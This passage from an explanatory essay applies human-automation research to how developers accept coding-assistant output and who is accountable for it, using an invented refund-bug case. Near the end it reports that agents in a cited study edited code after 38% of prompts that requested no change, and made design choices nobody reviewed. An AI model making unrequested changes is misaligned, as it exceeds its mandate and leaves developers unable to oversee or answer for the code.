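# Does research on human-automation interaction predict how developers accept LLM output and who answers for it?

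## What it means to accept an AI system's code and to answer for it

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people share work with machines that do tasks people used to do. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied when pilots, plant operators and other professionals rely on such machines too much or too little, and who takes the blame for errors. Software developers are now in a comparable position. Large language models, which learn to produce text and code from huge amounts of both, write a growing share of the programs that companies run, and people decide, with varying care, whether to put that code into use. The older research might predict how developers make that decision and who answers for the consequences, or writing software might differ too much from flying a plane for the findings to apply.

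An invented case illustrates the terms. A developer at a subscription company maintains a function that charges customers' cards. The company wants to offer refunds, so the developer asks an AI assistant to add them, looks over the result and ships it. The code refunds the subscription's list price instead of what the customer paid after any discount, but it passes its tests because none of them involves a discount. Ten days later, someone in finance notices that the company has refunded some customers more than they paid.

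### The assistants, and where a person says yes

Different kinds of assistant produce the refund code in different ways. With code completion, the developer types the first line of a refund function in an editor, and the model proposes the next few lines in grey, which the developer can accept with one keystroke. With a chat assistant, the developer describes the task in a separate conversation, gets back a block of code with an explanation, and copies the code into the editor. A coding agent does far more of the work. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, define one as a language model combined with a "harness", the software that lets the model read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Given the refund request, an agent might search the codebase for the billing module, change five files, add a database column, run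 the tests, fix any failures and return the finished change. In their survey of August and September 2026, 66% of respondents used chat assistants and 59% used agents that run in a terminal, though the researchers recruited through their own networks and LinkedIn groups and ended up with many heavy users.

Acceptance means letting output take effect, and it can happen at four points. The smallest is the suggestion, where a developer uses a keystroke or a paste to add some lines to their own working copy. Those lines cannot yet harm a customer.

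An agent can also present a plan before it changes anything. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a plan mode in which the model can only read and presents a plan before execution, according to Anthropic's *SDK Permissions*. A developer who approves "add a refund function, store refunds in a new table, write tests" has accepted an approach without seeing any code, and can catch only the mistakes that are visible in the plan. Anthropic sorted the decisions in Claude Code sessions into planning and execution, and found that people made on average about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Reading the list price instead of the price paid is an execution decision, so an ordinary plan would not show it.

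While it works, the agent may ask the user for permission before a particular action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode requires this for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Users can instead choose a setting that approves file edits automatically or one that skips permission checks altogether. In another setting, auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode from August 14. The second model may therefore approve an action, and the user's only decision may be to keep the default setting.

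The last point of acceptance is the merge. Developers who share a codebase usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the main version. After the merge, the refund code is the company's code, and in many firms it then reaches customers with no further human step. A different decider can accept the same change at each point. The developer approves the plan, the reviewing model allows the commands at the permission prompt, and a colleague approves the merge. The developer and the colleague may each assume that the other considered discounts.

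In interviews reported in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), practitioners also sort assistants by role. A "tool" suggests while a person decides and owns the result, whereas a "teammate" contributes to the reasoning or the decision, and authority is shared or unclear. These roles do not correspond to kinds of software. A developer can use an agent as a tool by dictating every step, or treat a chat assistant as a teammate by adopting its reasoning about how refunds should work.

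### Taken, checked, answered for

"The developer accepted the code" runs together three questions whose answers need not agree.

Was the output taken? This is a fact about behaviour, and the logs of an editor or a code repository usually settle it.

Logs are much less help in showing whether code was adequately checked, because checking is judged by what it catches. Effective oversight is checking that finds and corrects a defect. The developer in the refund case looked over the code and may have felt careful doing it, but missed the defect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when permission prompts come so often that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The log of such a session records human approval for every command, including those that nobody read. To find out whether a way of working produces effective oversight,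 researchers need to use cases with known defects and count how often people find them. How much checking is adequate also depends on the stakes. A glance may be enough for the colour of a button, but not for code that moves money.

The public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the refund case, the actor might be the developer, the reviewer or a manager, and the forum might be the finance department or an angry customer. Answering for the code takes more than a name in the change history, which will list the developer beside code that they did not write and may not understand.

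Checking code and being able to answer for it do not always go together. A developer who merged the refund function unread can still honestly explain that the deadline was that afternoon and that reading it properly would have taken until the next day. A colleague may also have checked the function thoroughly and then left the company, leaving sound code that nobody can explain. A rise in the share of suggestions that developers keep is therefore not, by itself, evidence of negligence or good judgement.

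### The responsibility gap

Philosophers were debating who answers for machines well before language models wrote code. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the common principle that people can justly be held responsible only if they had control, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives based on them. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. If someone burns the house down with a candle that works normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

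Machines that learn while in use do not fit this division. One of Matthias's examples is an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The lift had changed its own parameters to suit the building's traffic, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the failure. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for them, and called this the responsibility gap.

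The same article describes how programmers lose control. A traditional programmer writes every statement and can explain it, so the errors are the programmer's own. When programs generate the code, the programmer controls the product only indirectly. The example in 2004 was genetic programming, which produces software through simulated evolution.

That description only partly fits the refund function. Neural networks troubled Matthias because nobody can look inside one and read what it has stored. This is true of the model that wrote the refund code, but the code itself is ordinary program text, which a developer with enough time and skill can read, test and correct. If a responsibility gap opens here, the more likely cause is the volume and speed of the output. Matthias allowed for that too, writing that supervision may be impossible "in principle or for economic reasons" and that nobody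 would need a diagnostic machine if an expert could stand beside every one. The remark about the diagnostic machine is too strong for code, because reading a function can be much quicker than writing it. It applies better to an agent that changes forty files in the time a person needs to read two.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the single gap is really at least four.

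- A culpability gap opens when someone suffers a wrong and nobody can fairly take the blame, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented it.
- A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain their own decisions to others, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software.
- A public accountability gap opens when public bodies can no longer explain their decisions to citizens, because the real discretion has moved to programmers, data analysts and private contractors.
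- An active responsibility gap opens when the people who build or use a system do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it.

They also do not limit responsibility gaps to machines that learn. Bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before AI, because many people each contributed a little to the harm. This makes their account easier to apply to software work than Matthias's. The refund error does not depend on a machine that learns on the job, but there is still a moral accountability gap if the developer cannot say why the function reads that price, and an active responsibility gap if the reviewer never saw testing the amounts as part of the job. A public accountability gap would arise only if the code belonged to a public body, such as a benefits agency.

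### The reply: whoever deploys it is responsible

The main reply to Matthias is that a person can be responsible without having control at the moment things go wrong. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) describe a driver who knows they have epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and badly injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but most people would still hold them responsible because they knew of the risk, were able to weigh it, and chose to drive. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that the same holds for someone who puts an autonomous system to use. Such a person cannot foresee the particular accident, but can foresee the kind of accident and should think about it beforehand. Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a gap in responsibility may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable, or where the person played no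 causal part or could not decide freely.

This argument is strong in the case of the refund function, because anyone who ships billing code knows it can pay out the wrong amount. Developers seem to accept the argument too. Ververs and colleagues found overwhelming agreement, among both users and non-users of agents, that developers must be accountable for an agent's mistakes.

Other philosophers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, distinguishes the choice to release a machine that nobody understands from the choice to hold nobody responsible when it fails. Discussions of a responsibility gap tend to merge the two, but the first choice does not force the second. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks there is too much responsibility around AI, if anything. The argument relies on the example of a lorry driver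 who runs over a child through no fault of their own. The driver is not to blame but still owes the family an answer, and it would be callous to call the accident bad luck and walk away. Kiener holds that anyone who causes a harm they were obliged to guard against must answer for it, even if they were not at fault. With AI, that can include engineers, testers, regulators and users together, and each person owes no less because others are also answerable.

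This is a strong case against the claim that nobody could rightly be responsible, but it helps the finance department less. The company needs to know why the function used the list price and where else the same error occurs, whereas the epileptic driver does not have to explain the seizure, and Kiener allows that "I did my best, but I failed" can sometimes be answer enough. The comparison with the driver also assumes a free choice. The driver could have taken the bus, but a developer whose employer requires the agent and expects thirty merged changes a week has less room to refuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a related objection to those they call "deflationists", who note that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable and that society accepts this when everyone took reasonable precautions. Bridges have settled standards of reasonable care, but it is disputed whether anyone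 can set such standards for AI in the same way.

In practice, there is an accountability gap for code when any one of three things is true. An organisation may have named nobody to answer for the code, so the developer points to the reviewer and the reviewer points to the tests. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar story about a bank loan, in which everyone points elsewhere. The organisation may have named someone who cannot explain the output. Or the named person may take the blame for something they could not control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position.

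Closing one of these gaps can open another. A rule that whoever merges the code is accountable for it immediately gives every change an accountable person. But the rule doesn't help that person explain the code, and if they have no time to read what they merge, they may be blamed for defects they had no real chance of catching.

### What a successful prediction would look like

A useful prediction about developers must specify, before the results are in, which arrangement will lead to unchecked acceptance or unclear responsibility more than some other arrangement. An arrangement includes the kind of assistant, the point of acceptance, the time and knowledge the person has, and who can stop the work. The general claim that people sometimes trust machines too much can't be tested this way, because it is consistent with anything developers do. Unchecked acceptance and unclear responsibility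 need separate tests, since a team can catch every defect and still not know who answers for the code.

A developer who sees only the finished change at the merge might miss the discount error more often than one who approved each edit along the way. The opposite is equally plausible, because forty prompts in an hour wear down attention and the developer may approve the fortieth without reading it carefully. Either result would be easy to explain afterwards, so it supports the older theory only if the theory predicted it beforehand, and counts against the theory if it predicted the opposite.

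## Levels of automation, misuse and disuse: what the older theory predicts

Much of the older theory goes back to work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed. Computers had begun to take over parts of that job. The operator of one experimental arm from the same period could store a routine for unscrewing a nut and start it with a single button. The arm turned the nut, pulled on it, and turned it again if it did not come loose. The operator watched and could take over at any time by moving the control stick.

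Such an operator no longer moves the arm, but still has to decide what it should do and notice when it goes wrong. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways of dividing the decisions between the person and the computer:

1. The person makes the whole decision and hands it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
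4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action, tells the person in plenty of time to stop it, and otherwise carries it out.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did only if asked.
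9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

Later versions of the list change the wording, especially at level 1, where the computer gives no help. Between levels 5 and 6, the machine goes from suggesting an action to acting unless someone stops it, and the difference matters most when nobody is paying attention. Suppose the developer in the refund case leaves a request from the agent unanswered and goes to lunch. At level 5 the agent waits, and no customer gets a wrong refund. At level 6 the time to object runs out and the code goes live. From level 7 upward the developer hears about the action only afterwards, if at all, and can undo it but not prevent it.

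The levels describe who selects an action, who can stop it and who learns of it. They don't describe how carefully anyone checks the action, so a developer who approves every command without reading it is still working at level 5.

Before such scales caught on, designers usually gave each task either to the person or to the machine, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Researchers became interested in intermediate levels as a way to keep people involved. An involved operator should have better situation awareness, meaning an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing. They should also suffer less from being "out of the loop", which means suddenly having to take over a process they have not been following.

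A single scale does not show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages, each with a level of its own:

- Information acquisition means gathering the facts, such as finding the code that charges customers' cards.
- Information analysis means working out what the facts imply, such as that a customer with a discount paid less than the list price.
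- Decision selection means choosing what to do, such as refunding the price paid.
- Action implementation means doing it, such as editing the files.

A search tool that finds every mention of "price" in a codebase automates almost all of the information gathering and leaves everything else to the developer.

Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model as a guide to how much designers should automate. A designer should first ask how a design affects the people who work with it, including their workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors would do. The risk of a decision is the harm from an error multiplied by its probability. Where that risk is low, Parasuraman and colleagues saw little problem with letting the machine decide, because even a complete failure would do little damage. For risky decisions,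 they advised designers to go no further than having the computer suggest an option and a person choose, unless events move too fast for a person to respond. They were more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information, provided that the automation was reliable.

Under this advice, an agent could choose the refund button's colour, but a person should choose the amount the function refunds.

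Keeping the choice with a person doesn't guarantee that the person thinks about it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) opens with the crew of a Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon near Cali, and the flight computer listed the matching beacons, with one at Bogotá first. The crew selected the first entry out of habit. The aircraft began turning towards Bogotá and soon hit a mountain. The computer had only offered options, which is near the bottom of the levels-of-automation scale.

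### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Trust, mental workload and risk can influence that choice.

Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can take the form of failing to monitor the machine or making a biased decision. According to Parasuraman and Riley, monitoring depends partly on how much other work the operator has, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how noticeable the indicators of its state are. Conditions are therefore worst for a busy operator who watches a machine that hardly ever fails on a display that hardly ever changes. Biased decisions come from letting a machine's cue take the place of looking for information and thinking it through. Dzindolet and colleagues credit the psychologists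 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka with coining the term "automation bias" for this. A person with this bias may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Disuse is relying on automation too little, and false alarms are a common cause. Parasuraman and Riley trace many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a danger arises in 1 of every 1,000 hours, and an alarm detects 99% of real dangers but also goes off in 5% of safe hours. Over 100,000 hours, it will sound for 99 of the 100 real dangers and in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe hours, so only about 2% of its alarms will be real. An operator who ignores an alarm will nearly always be right, even though the alarm catches almost every danger. The designer could make the alarm less sensitive, but it would then miss more real dangers. The same arithmetic applies to software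 that posts warnings on pull requests when serious defects are rare.

Abuse happens when designers automate functions, or managers introduce the automation, without properly considering how it affects human performance. It tends to leave the operator with whatever the machine cannot do. A company might buy a coding agent because it writes code quickly, and only later find that it has unintentionally left its developers to spend their days approving changes faster than they can read them. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse, which makes blame harder to judge. The developer who approves a change unread is misusing the agent, but the manager who set the pace may have caused that misuse.

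Judging whether someone relies on an aid too much or too little requires a standard. Dzindolet and colleagues use a rational decision-maker, who relies on an aid when that brings the greatest gain or the smallest loss. Failing to rely on it then is disuse, and relying on it when one's own judgement would do better is misuse. If a developer rejects 70% of an assistant's suggestions, we can't tell whether that is disuse without knowing how good the suggestions were and how well the developer would have done alone.

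Parasuraman and Riley also warned that automation use is hard to predict, because the factors interact and individuals differ greatly. Two developers with the same assistant, deadline and code might behave quite differently. The theory can still predict that one way of working will produce more misuse than another across many people, but Parasuraman and Riley gave little reason to expect accurate predictions about one person.

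### Matching trust to what the machine can do

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), made trust central to explaining both misuse and disuse. They define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. People tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

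On this account, trust matters most when a system is too complex to understand fully and direct supervision is impractical. These conditions fit a developer who receives a forty-file change from an agent better than one who receives a single suggested line.

Trust, however, is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on, and a developer with a deadline in an hour may ship code they do not trust. A log of accepted suggestions therefore cannot measure trust by itself.

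Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a system's real capability "calibration". Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. A finer measure, resolution, is how closely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Resolution is poor if a large change in what the system can do barely changes the person's trust. Another, specificity, is the degree to which trust attaches to particular parts or functions of a system instead of the whole.

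Suppose an assistant gets 95% of changes to web pages right but only 65% of changes to billing code, and a developer makes equal numbers of each. If the developer expects 80% of all changes to be right, they have the correct average, but they will distrust the assistant on web pages and check them more than they need to, and overtrust it on billing code and check that less than they should. Trusting the assistant more or less overall would not help. The developer has to learn where it is weak, which is difficult if billing errors take ten days to discover.

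### Where the "teammate" came from

This theory places automation on a scale rather than dividing machines into tools and teammates, and a system can have a different level of automation at each of the four stages. Lee and See describe reliance as "often a more graded process" than switching a machine on or off, although they treat it as a switch to keep the discussion manageable. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* points out that much of the research on people and automated systems assumed the machine was a subordinate aid. Researchers therefore had little need for a separate category for teammates.

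Dzindolet and colleagues were already writing about the human-computer "team", in quotation marks, and noted that many researchers regarded it as a group with one nonhuman member. They used the comparison to borrow explanations from the psychology of groups, but did not ask which machines qualify as members.

That question arose with research on "human-autonomy teams". In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) compare two machines to which a pilot might entrust their life. The pilot treats an autopilot as part of the plane's controls and sets a heading much as they would choose a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil from a dangerous mission in which an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman. The autopilot's job is predictable and easy to verify, whereas the pilot has to hand control to the drone and trust that it will help when needed. Lyons and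 colleagues argue that people ordinarily treat a machine as a tool, but that it can become a teammate when person and machine depend heavily on each other. They link tools to "automation", which works only in situations that a designer or operator set beforehand, and potential teammates to "autonomy", which can handle situations it was not designed for and has some authority to direct its own actions.

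A review with the same main title, *Human–Autonomy Teaming* by O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022), needed a firm threshold for including studies. People and autonomous agents had to work interdependently towards a common goal, and the agent had to have a unique role and some capacity to direct its own behaviour. The search found 76 such studies. According to slides about the review published by the National Academies, researchers had been using the new term loosely and confusing automation with teams, so there was a "need to draw a line in the sand". The slides also show levels of autonomy as a continuum, and how much agency is enough remains a matter of judgement. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, asks for "a significant degree of agency", while the slides about the review omit "significant".

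Researchers have found it hard to keep tools and teammates separate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reduced about 6,000 papers to 133 and excluded studies in which people were just using an AI-supported tool. Yet they had deliberately widened their search to include decision-support systems, which many people would call tools. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* sets a stricter standard that few coding sessions would meet, defining teaming as the closest kind of collaboration plus social bonding. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, put both categories in their title but studied levels of autonomy, meaning how much decision-making responsibility the agents receive.

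Calling something a teammate doesn't settle who is in charge. Wang and colleagues describe teams in which humans and agents share goals and divide responsibilities, but insist that people must keep the final decision in fields such as healthcare and aviation. A coding agent that works on its own tasks in parallel with a developer could well count as a teammate under the test in O'Neill and colleagues' review, even if the developer approves every merge. The practitioners who told Vishwarupe and colleagues that a teammate shares authority were using the word differently.

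Lyons and colleagues say that the distinction between automation and autonomy lies "in the eye of the human beholder", because machines run on algorithms either way. They also distinguish autonomy from seeming human. Paro, a robot baby seal, draws strong social responses but has no autonomy, whereas a warehouse cart may plan its own work without any social relationship with the people around it. A friendly chat assistant that cannot change the codebase is closer to the seal, and a terse agent that merges its own changes is closer to the cart. Research on workplaces suggests that people do not readily accept AI as a teammate. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review from May 2026, reports that they tend to see it as subordinate. It also finds that more autonomy is neither good nor bad in general, and that much depends on how people and machines share control.

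Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues for building very capable tools instead. On the ten-level scale, the machine gains control as the person loses it. Shneiderman treats human control and computer automation as separate quantities, so a designer can aim for high levels of both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure while the photographer frames the picture and presses the shutter. Some cases call for only one of the two, since an airbag has to open without human input and a pianist wants no automated help with the keys. Shneiderman warns against too much human control as well as too much computer control, but the aim is for people to become more capable while they keep mastery and responsibility.

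This is attractive, and it exposes a limitation of a one-dimensional scale. But the camera may be too easy a case, because a photographer can see at a glance whether the picture is in focus. It takes a developer more than a glance to tell whether a refund function handles discounts. A developer may have all the controls they want over an agent and still lack the time or knowledge to use them.

### Five predictions

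None of these authors stated the five predictions below. They are inferences from the theory, framed for developers who use language models.

The authority prediction is that ownership of a result is clearest where a person selects the decision. At levels 1 to 3 a person makes the selection and should be able to give reasons for it. At levels 4 and 5 the machine selects and the person only goes along with it, and from level 6 upward an action that no person chose may take effect. It also matters which stage of the work is automated. An agent that picks the refund amount should weaken the developer's ownership, while one that only types out the developer's decision should not. A developer who wrote "refund what the customer paid" in the instructions should therefore claim the decision, and be able to explain it, more often than one who approved a finished change. The prediction fails if people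 are just as ready to own and explain code at every level, perhaps because a company rule makes them. It is the least secure of the five, because the levels come from research on performance and control that barely covers who should answer for the outcome. It also predicts nothing about defects, since a person can make the selection and still get it wrong, as the crew near Cali did.

Parasuraman and Riley point out that reliability and workload affect monitoring, so repeated success should make developers complacent and reduce their checking. A developer who has merged two hundred sound changes in a row should catch a smaller share of the defects in the next batch than one whose assistant fails every tenth time, especially if the first developer also has other work to do. If a long run of success does not change the share of defects developers catch, the theory is wrong about them.

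Developers can check less and still get better results if the assistant improves enough. Suppose 10 changes in every 100 contain a defect and the developer catches 80% of them, so 2 get through. The assistant then improves until only 2 changes in 100 contain a defect, and the developer relaxes and catches 40%. Now 1.2 defects get through per 100 changes, so customers are better off even though the developer has become complacent. If the developer stopped checking altogether, 2 would get through, and the better assistant would have brought no gain in safety. Whether complacency does harm therefore depends on how quickly checking declines compared with the defect rate, and on whether the remaining defects are the serious ones.

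The older theory predicts that more automation helps routine work but hurts when the automation fails. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends a model of this trade-off based on the "degree of automation", which combines levels and stages. The degree rises when the machine gets more authority at one stage or takes over a later stage. A person who has done less of the work should then find it harder to notice a failure and recover from it. Developers using an agent should therefore finish ordinary changes sooner than developers using code completion, but take longer to find and repair a defect when the change contains one. A study that times only successful tasks can test only the first of these predictions. Evidence that agents help in both situations, or in neither, would count against the trade-off.

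Using an agent can save or lose time overall. If an agent saves one hour on every change it gets right and adds twenty hours to every change it gets wrong, it breaks even when it fails on 1 change in 21. A more reliable agent fails less often, but its users may get less practice at repairs, which would make each failure take longer to fix.

People who expect to justify their accuracy should check more than people who do not. This prediction rests on diffusion of responsibility, the third explanation that Dzindolet and colleagues take from Mosier and Skitka. People can produce less in a group than they would alone, and a person working with a machine may slacken in a similar way because the job no longer seems entirely theirs. Dzindolet and colleagues also expect rewards for success and penalties for failure to influence reliance. A developer who knows they will have to explain the refund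 amounts to the finance department should find more errors in them than one who knows only that their name will appear in the change history. The prediction applies only when people expect to justify accuracy, because someone who has to justify how many changes they merged this week has a reason to check less.

Diffusion of responsibility also makes extra reviewers less valuable than they appear. If one reviewer working alone catches 80% of defects, 20% get through. Two such reviewers working independently would let through only 4%. But if each relies on the other and catches just 50%, 25% get through, which is worse than having one reviewer. Replacing the second person with an AI reviewer might have the same effect if the remaining human treats the AI as sharing the job.

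Finally, the theory predicts that visible errors lead to disuse. Parasuraman and Riley tie disuse to false alarms, and Dzindolet and colleagues describe an early hypothesis that trust falls quickly after a failure and recovers slowly, though participants in the experiments that tested it rarely changed how they worked. If two assistants had the same overall accuracy, developers would reject more good output from the one whose mistakes were easier to see. Developers whose trust is specific would limit their rejection to the kind of task that went wrong.

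Disuse and complacency are opposite predictions, and which one applies depends on how visible the errors are, so a researcher has to record that visibility before looking at what developers do. If an assistant keeps calling functions that do not exist, the program will break as soon as anyone runs it, and the theory predicts that developers will abandon the assistant even if the rest of its work is sound. If the assistant writes tidy code that occasionally refunds the wrong amount, the theory predicts that they will keep trusting it until someone checks the accounts.

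## How well the levels describe systems that write code and text

The authority and trade-off predictions both depend on a researcher being able to tell which level an assistant works at. The refund function is a good test of this because a developer could get the same code in four ways.

In the first version, inline completion, the developer accepts the model's proposed lines with a keystroke. In the second, a chat edit, the developer copies the code from a conversation. In the third, an agent searches the codebase and proposes a plan. The developer approves it, the agent edits the files without asking again, and a colleague approves the merge. In the last version, the developer writes one sentence of instructions and goes home. The agent writes the code, runs the tests, merges the change when they pass, and posts a message to the team.

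The ten levels describe decisions and actions, so the table uses their numbers only for the last two stages. It rates the first two stages low, medium or high, depending on how much of each stage the software does instead of the developer.

| Way of making the change | Gathering information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline completion | Low | Low | 3 | 5 |
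| Chat edit | Low | Medium | 4 | 1 |
| Agent with an approved plan | High | High | 5 | 7 for edits, 5 for the merge |
| Agent that merges unattended | High | High | 7 | 7 |

Several of these ratings are debatable. An editor automatically sends nearby code to the model, which might justify more than "low" for gathering, but the developer still has to find out how discounts work. The choice between 3 and 4 in the selection column is harder, because a single block of code could count as either a suggestion or a selection. Completion gets a 3 because the developer is already writing the function and probably has some idea of the next line. The chat assistant gets a 4 because it returns a whole design that the developer had not begun. Under the authority prediction, ownership weakens between exactly these two levels, so a researcher who rated both at 3 would derive a different prediction from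 the same theory.

The chat edit is higher than completion in the selection column but lower in the last column, so neither is more automated overall. It is lower in the last column because the chat user copies the code by hand, while the editor inserts a completion itself. An "apply" button would raise the chat edit from 1 to 5 in that column without changing who chose the refund amount.

The unattended agent is at level 7 because it reports what it did. It would be at level 6 if it waited an hour for objections before merging, and at level 8 if it left only an entry in the change history. It is not at level 10 because the developer decided that there should be refunds.

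*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) uses a single scale without stages. It places predictive assistants at levels 2 to 3 and agents at level 5 or from 6 upward, which agrees with the selection column. The paper also examines 29,585 completed pull requests from five AI coding tools. With Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot's agent, the agent started at least 96% of the pull requests, but automated accounts authorised fewer than 0.1% of the merges. Unattended merging was therefore rare, although 94% of the pull requests date from April to September 2025 and habits may have changed since. When software carried out a merge, the log recorded the account that executed it but not the person who had decided to allow it. That person may have written a rule months earlier that merges any change whose tests pass.

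### One session, several levels

The table treats each way of working as fixed, but developers switch between them. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a Brazilian software company built for its own developers. In approval mode, the agent can read files freely but has to ask before it edits one or runs a shell command. In autonomous mode, it rarely interrupts. Developers typically began in approval mode and moved to autonomous mode as their confidence grew, and the company later added a planning mode for complex tasks. The builders report this pattern from their own observation and give no measured rate. A developer might also switch within one afternoon, approving a plan and then the first six edits one at a time (level 5), letting the agent write the tests unattended (level 7), and typing the discount rule by hand (level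 1).

Assigning a level to a product makes this worse. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), one of several works that borrow the levels of driving automation, lists GitHub Copilot as an example of level 2, where the tool turns a described function into a block of code, but the Copilot in Chung and Hassan's data opens pull requests by itself. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) avoids the problem by defining its six levels by what the agent may do without permission, and notes that they "describe how an agent is used rather than the product itself". *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that how much autonomy they gave agents depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work, so two colleagues using the same agent for the same task may be at different levels.

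The order of a supervisor's work also changes with coding agents. Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the original list of levels, described supervision as a loop in which a person plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. In the model based on these drawings, teaching mostly comes after the developer has reviewed some output, and waiting is a separate stage. The developers also fix code by hand and store recurring guidance for later sessions. The researchers had shown them Sheridan's loop first, which probably made their drawings more like it, so the differences are more informative than the similarities. Park and colleagues plausibly suggest that the differences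 arise because older systems carried out goals or instructions that a person had specified, whereas a coding agent also works out how to do the task.

### Decisions that nobody noticed

An operator who approves opening a valve knows what will open, but a developer who approves the refund change also approves its use of the list price, whether or not they saw that line. The table's level 5 is right for the approach, which the developer read in the plan. The refund amount is closer to level 8, where the computer reports what it did only if asked. The developer can find out from the code which price it uses, but only if they think to check.

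*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested how agents choose among implementations that do the same job, such as different ways of writing field names or handling errors. In a repository with no example to follow, the agents never picked the researchers' designated alternative for five of six such choices, and picked it almost every time for the sixth. Agents evidently have strong habits, and the finished code doesn't show that another option existed. This is mostly harmless when the options are equivalent, but a similar habit could also decide between options that aren't, such as the list price and the price paid.

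Missing rules are even harder to notice, because a reviewer who reads only the new code sees no sign of them. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an agent rewriting an old system carried over the rules that appeared as explicit checks in the old code but left out several that were expressed indirectly. One of the missing rules stopped users from deleting certain codes, based partly on a value that the system loaded from its database at startup.

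Agents also make changes that nobody requested. In the sessions that *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) analysed, the agent changed code after 38% of prompts that had not asked for a code change. Participants inspected the changed lines after 67% of responses that changed code. Newer agents may follow instructions more closely, but a developer who asks only for an explanation has little reason to look for edits.

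Line-by-line reading may not reveal a poor overall structure either. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites Konrad and colleagues, who argue that agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews. It also cites Larsen and Moghaddam, who found no change in the number of "architectural smells", or warning signs of poor structure, after Java projects adopted agents. An unreviewed decision can be a good one, but the developer can neither take credit for it nor explain it.

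*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) proposes that the assistant ask the programmer about design choices and keep the answers in an editable record linked to the code. In the refund case, the assistant might ask whether to refund the list price or the price paid. That would move the choice of amount from level 8 back to level 2, but only if the assistant identifies it as a choice to ask about.

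### Checking without an alarm

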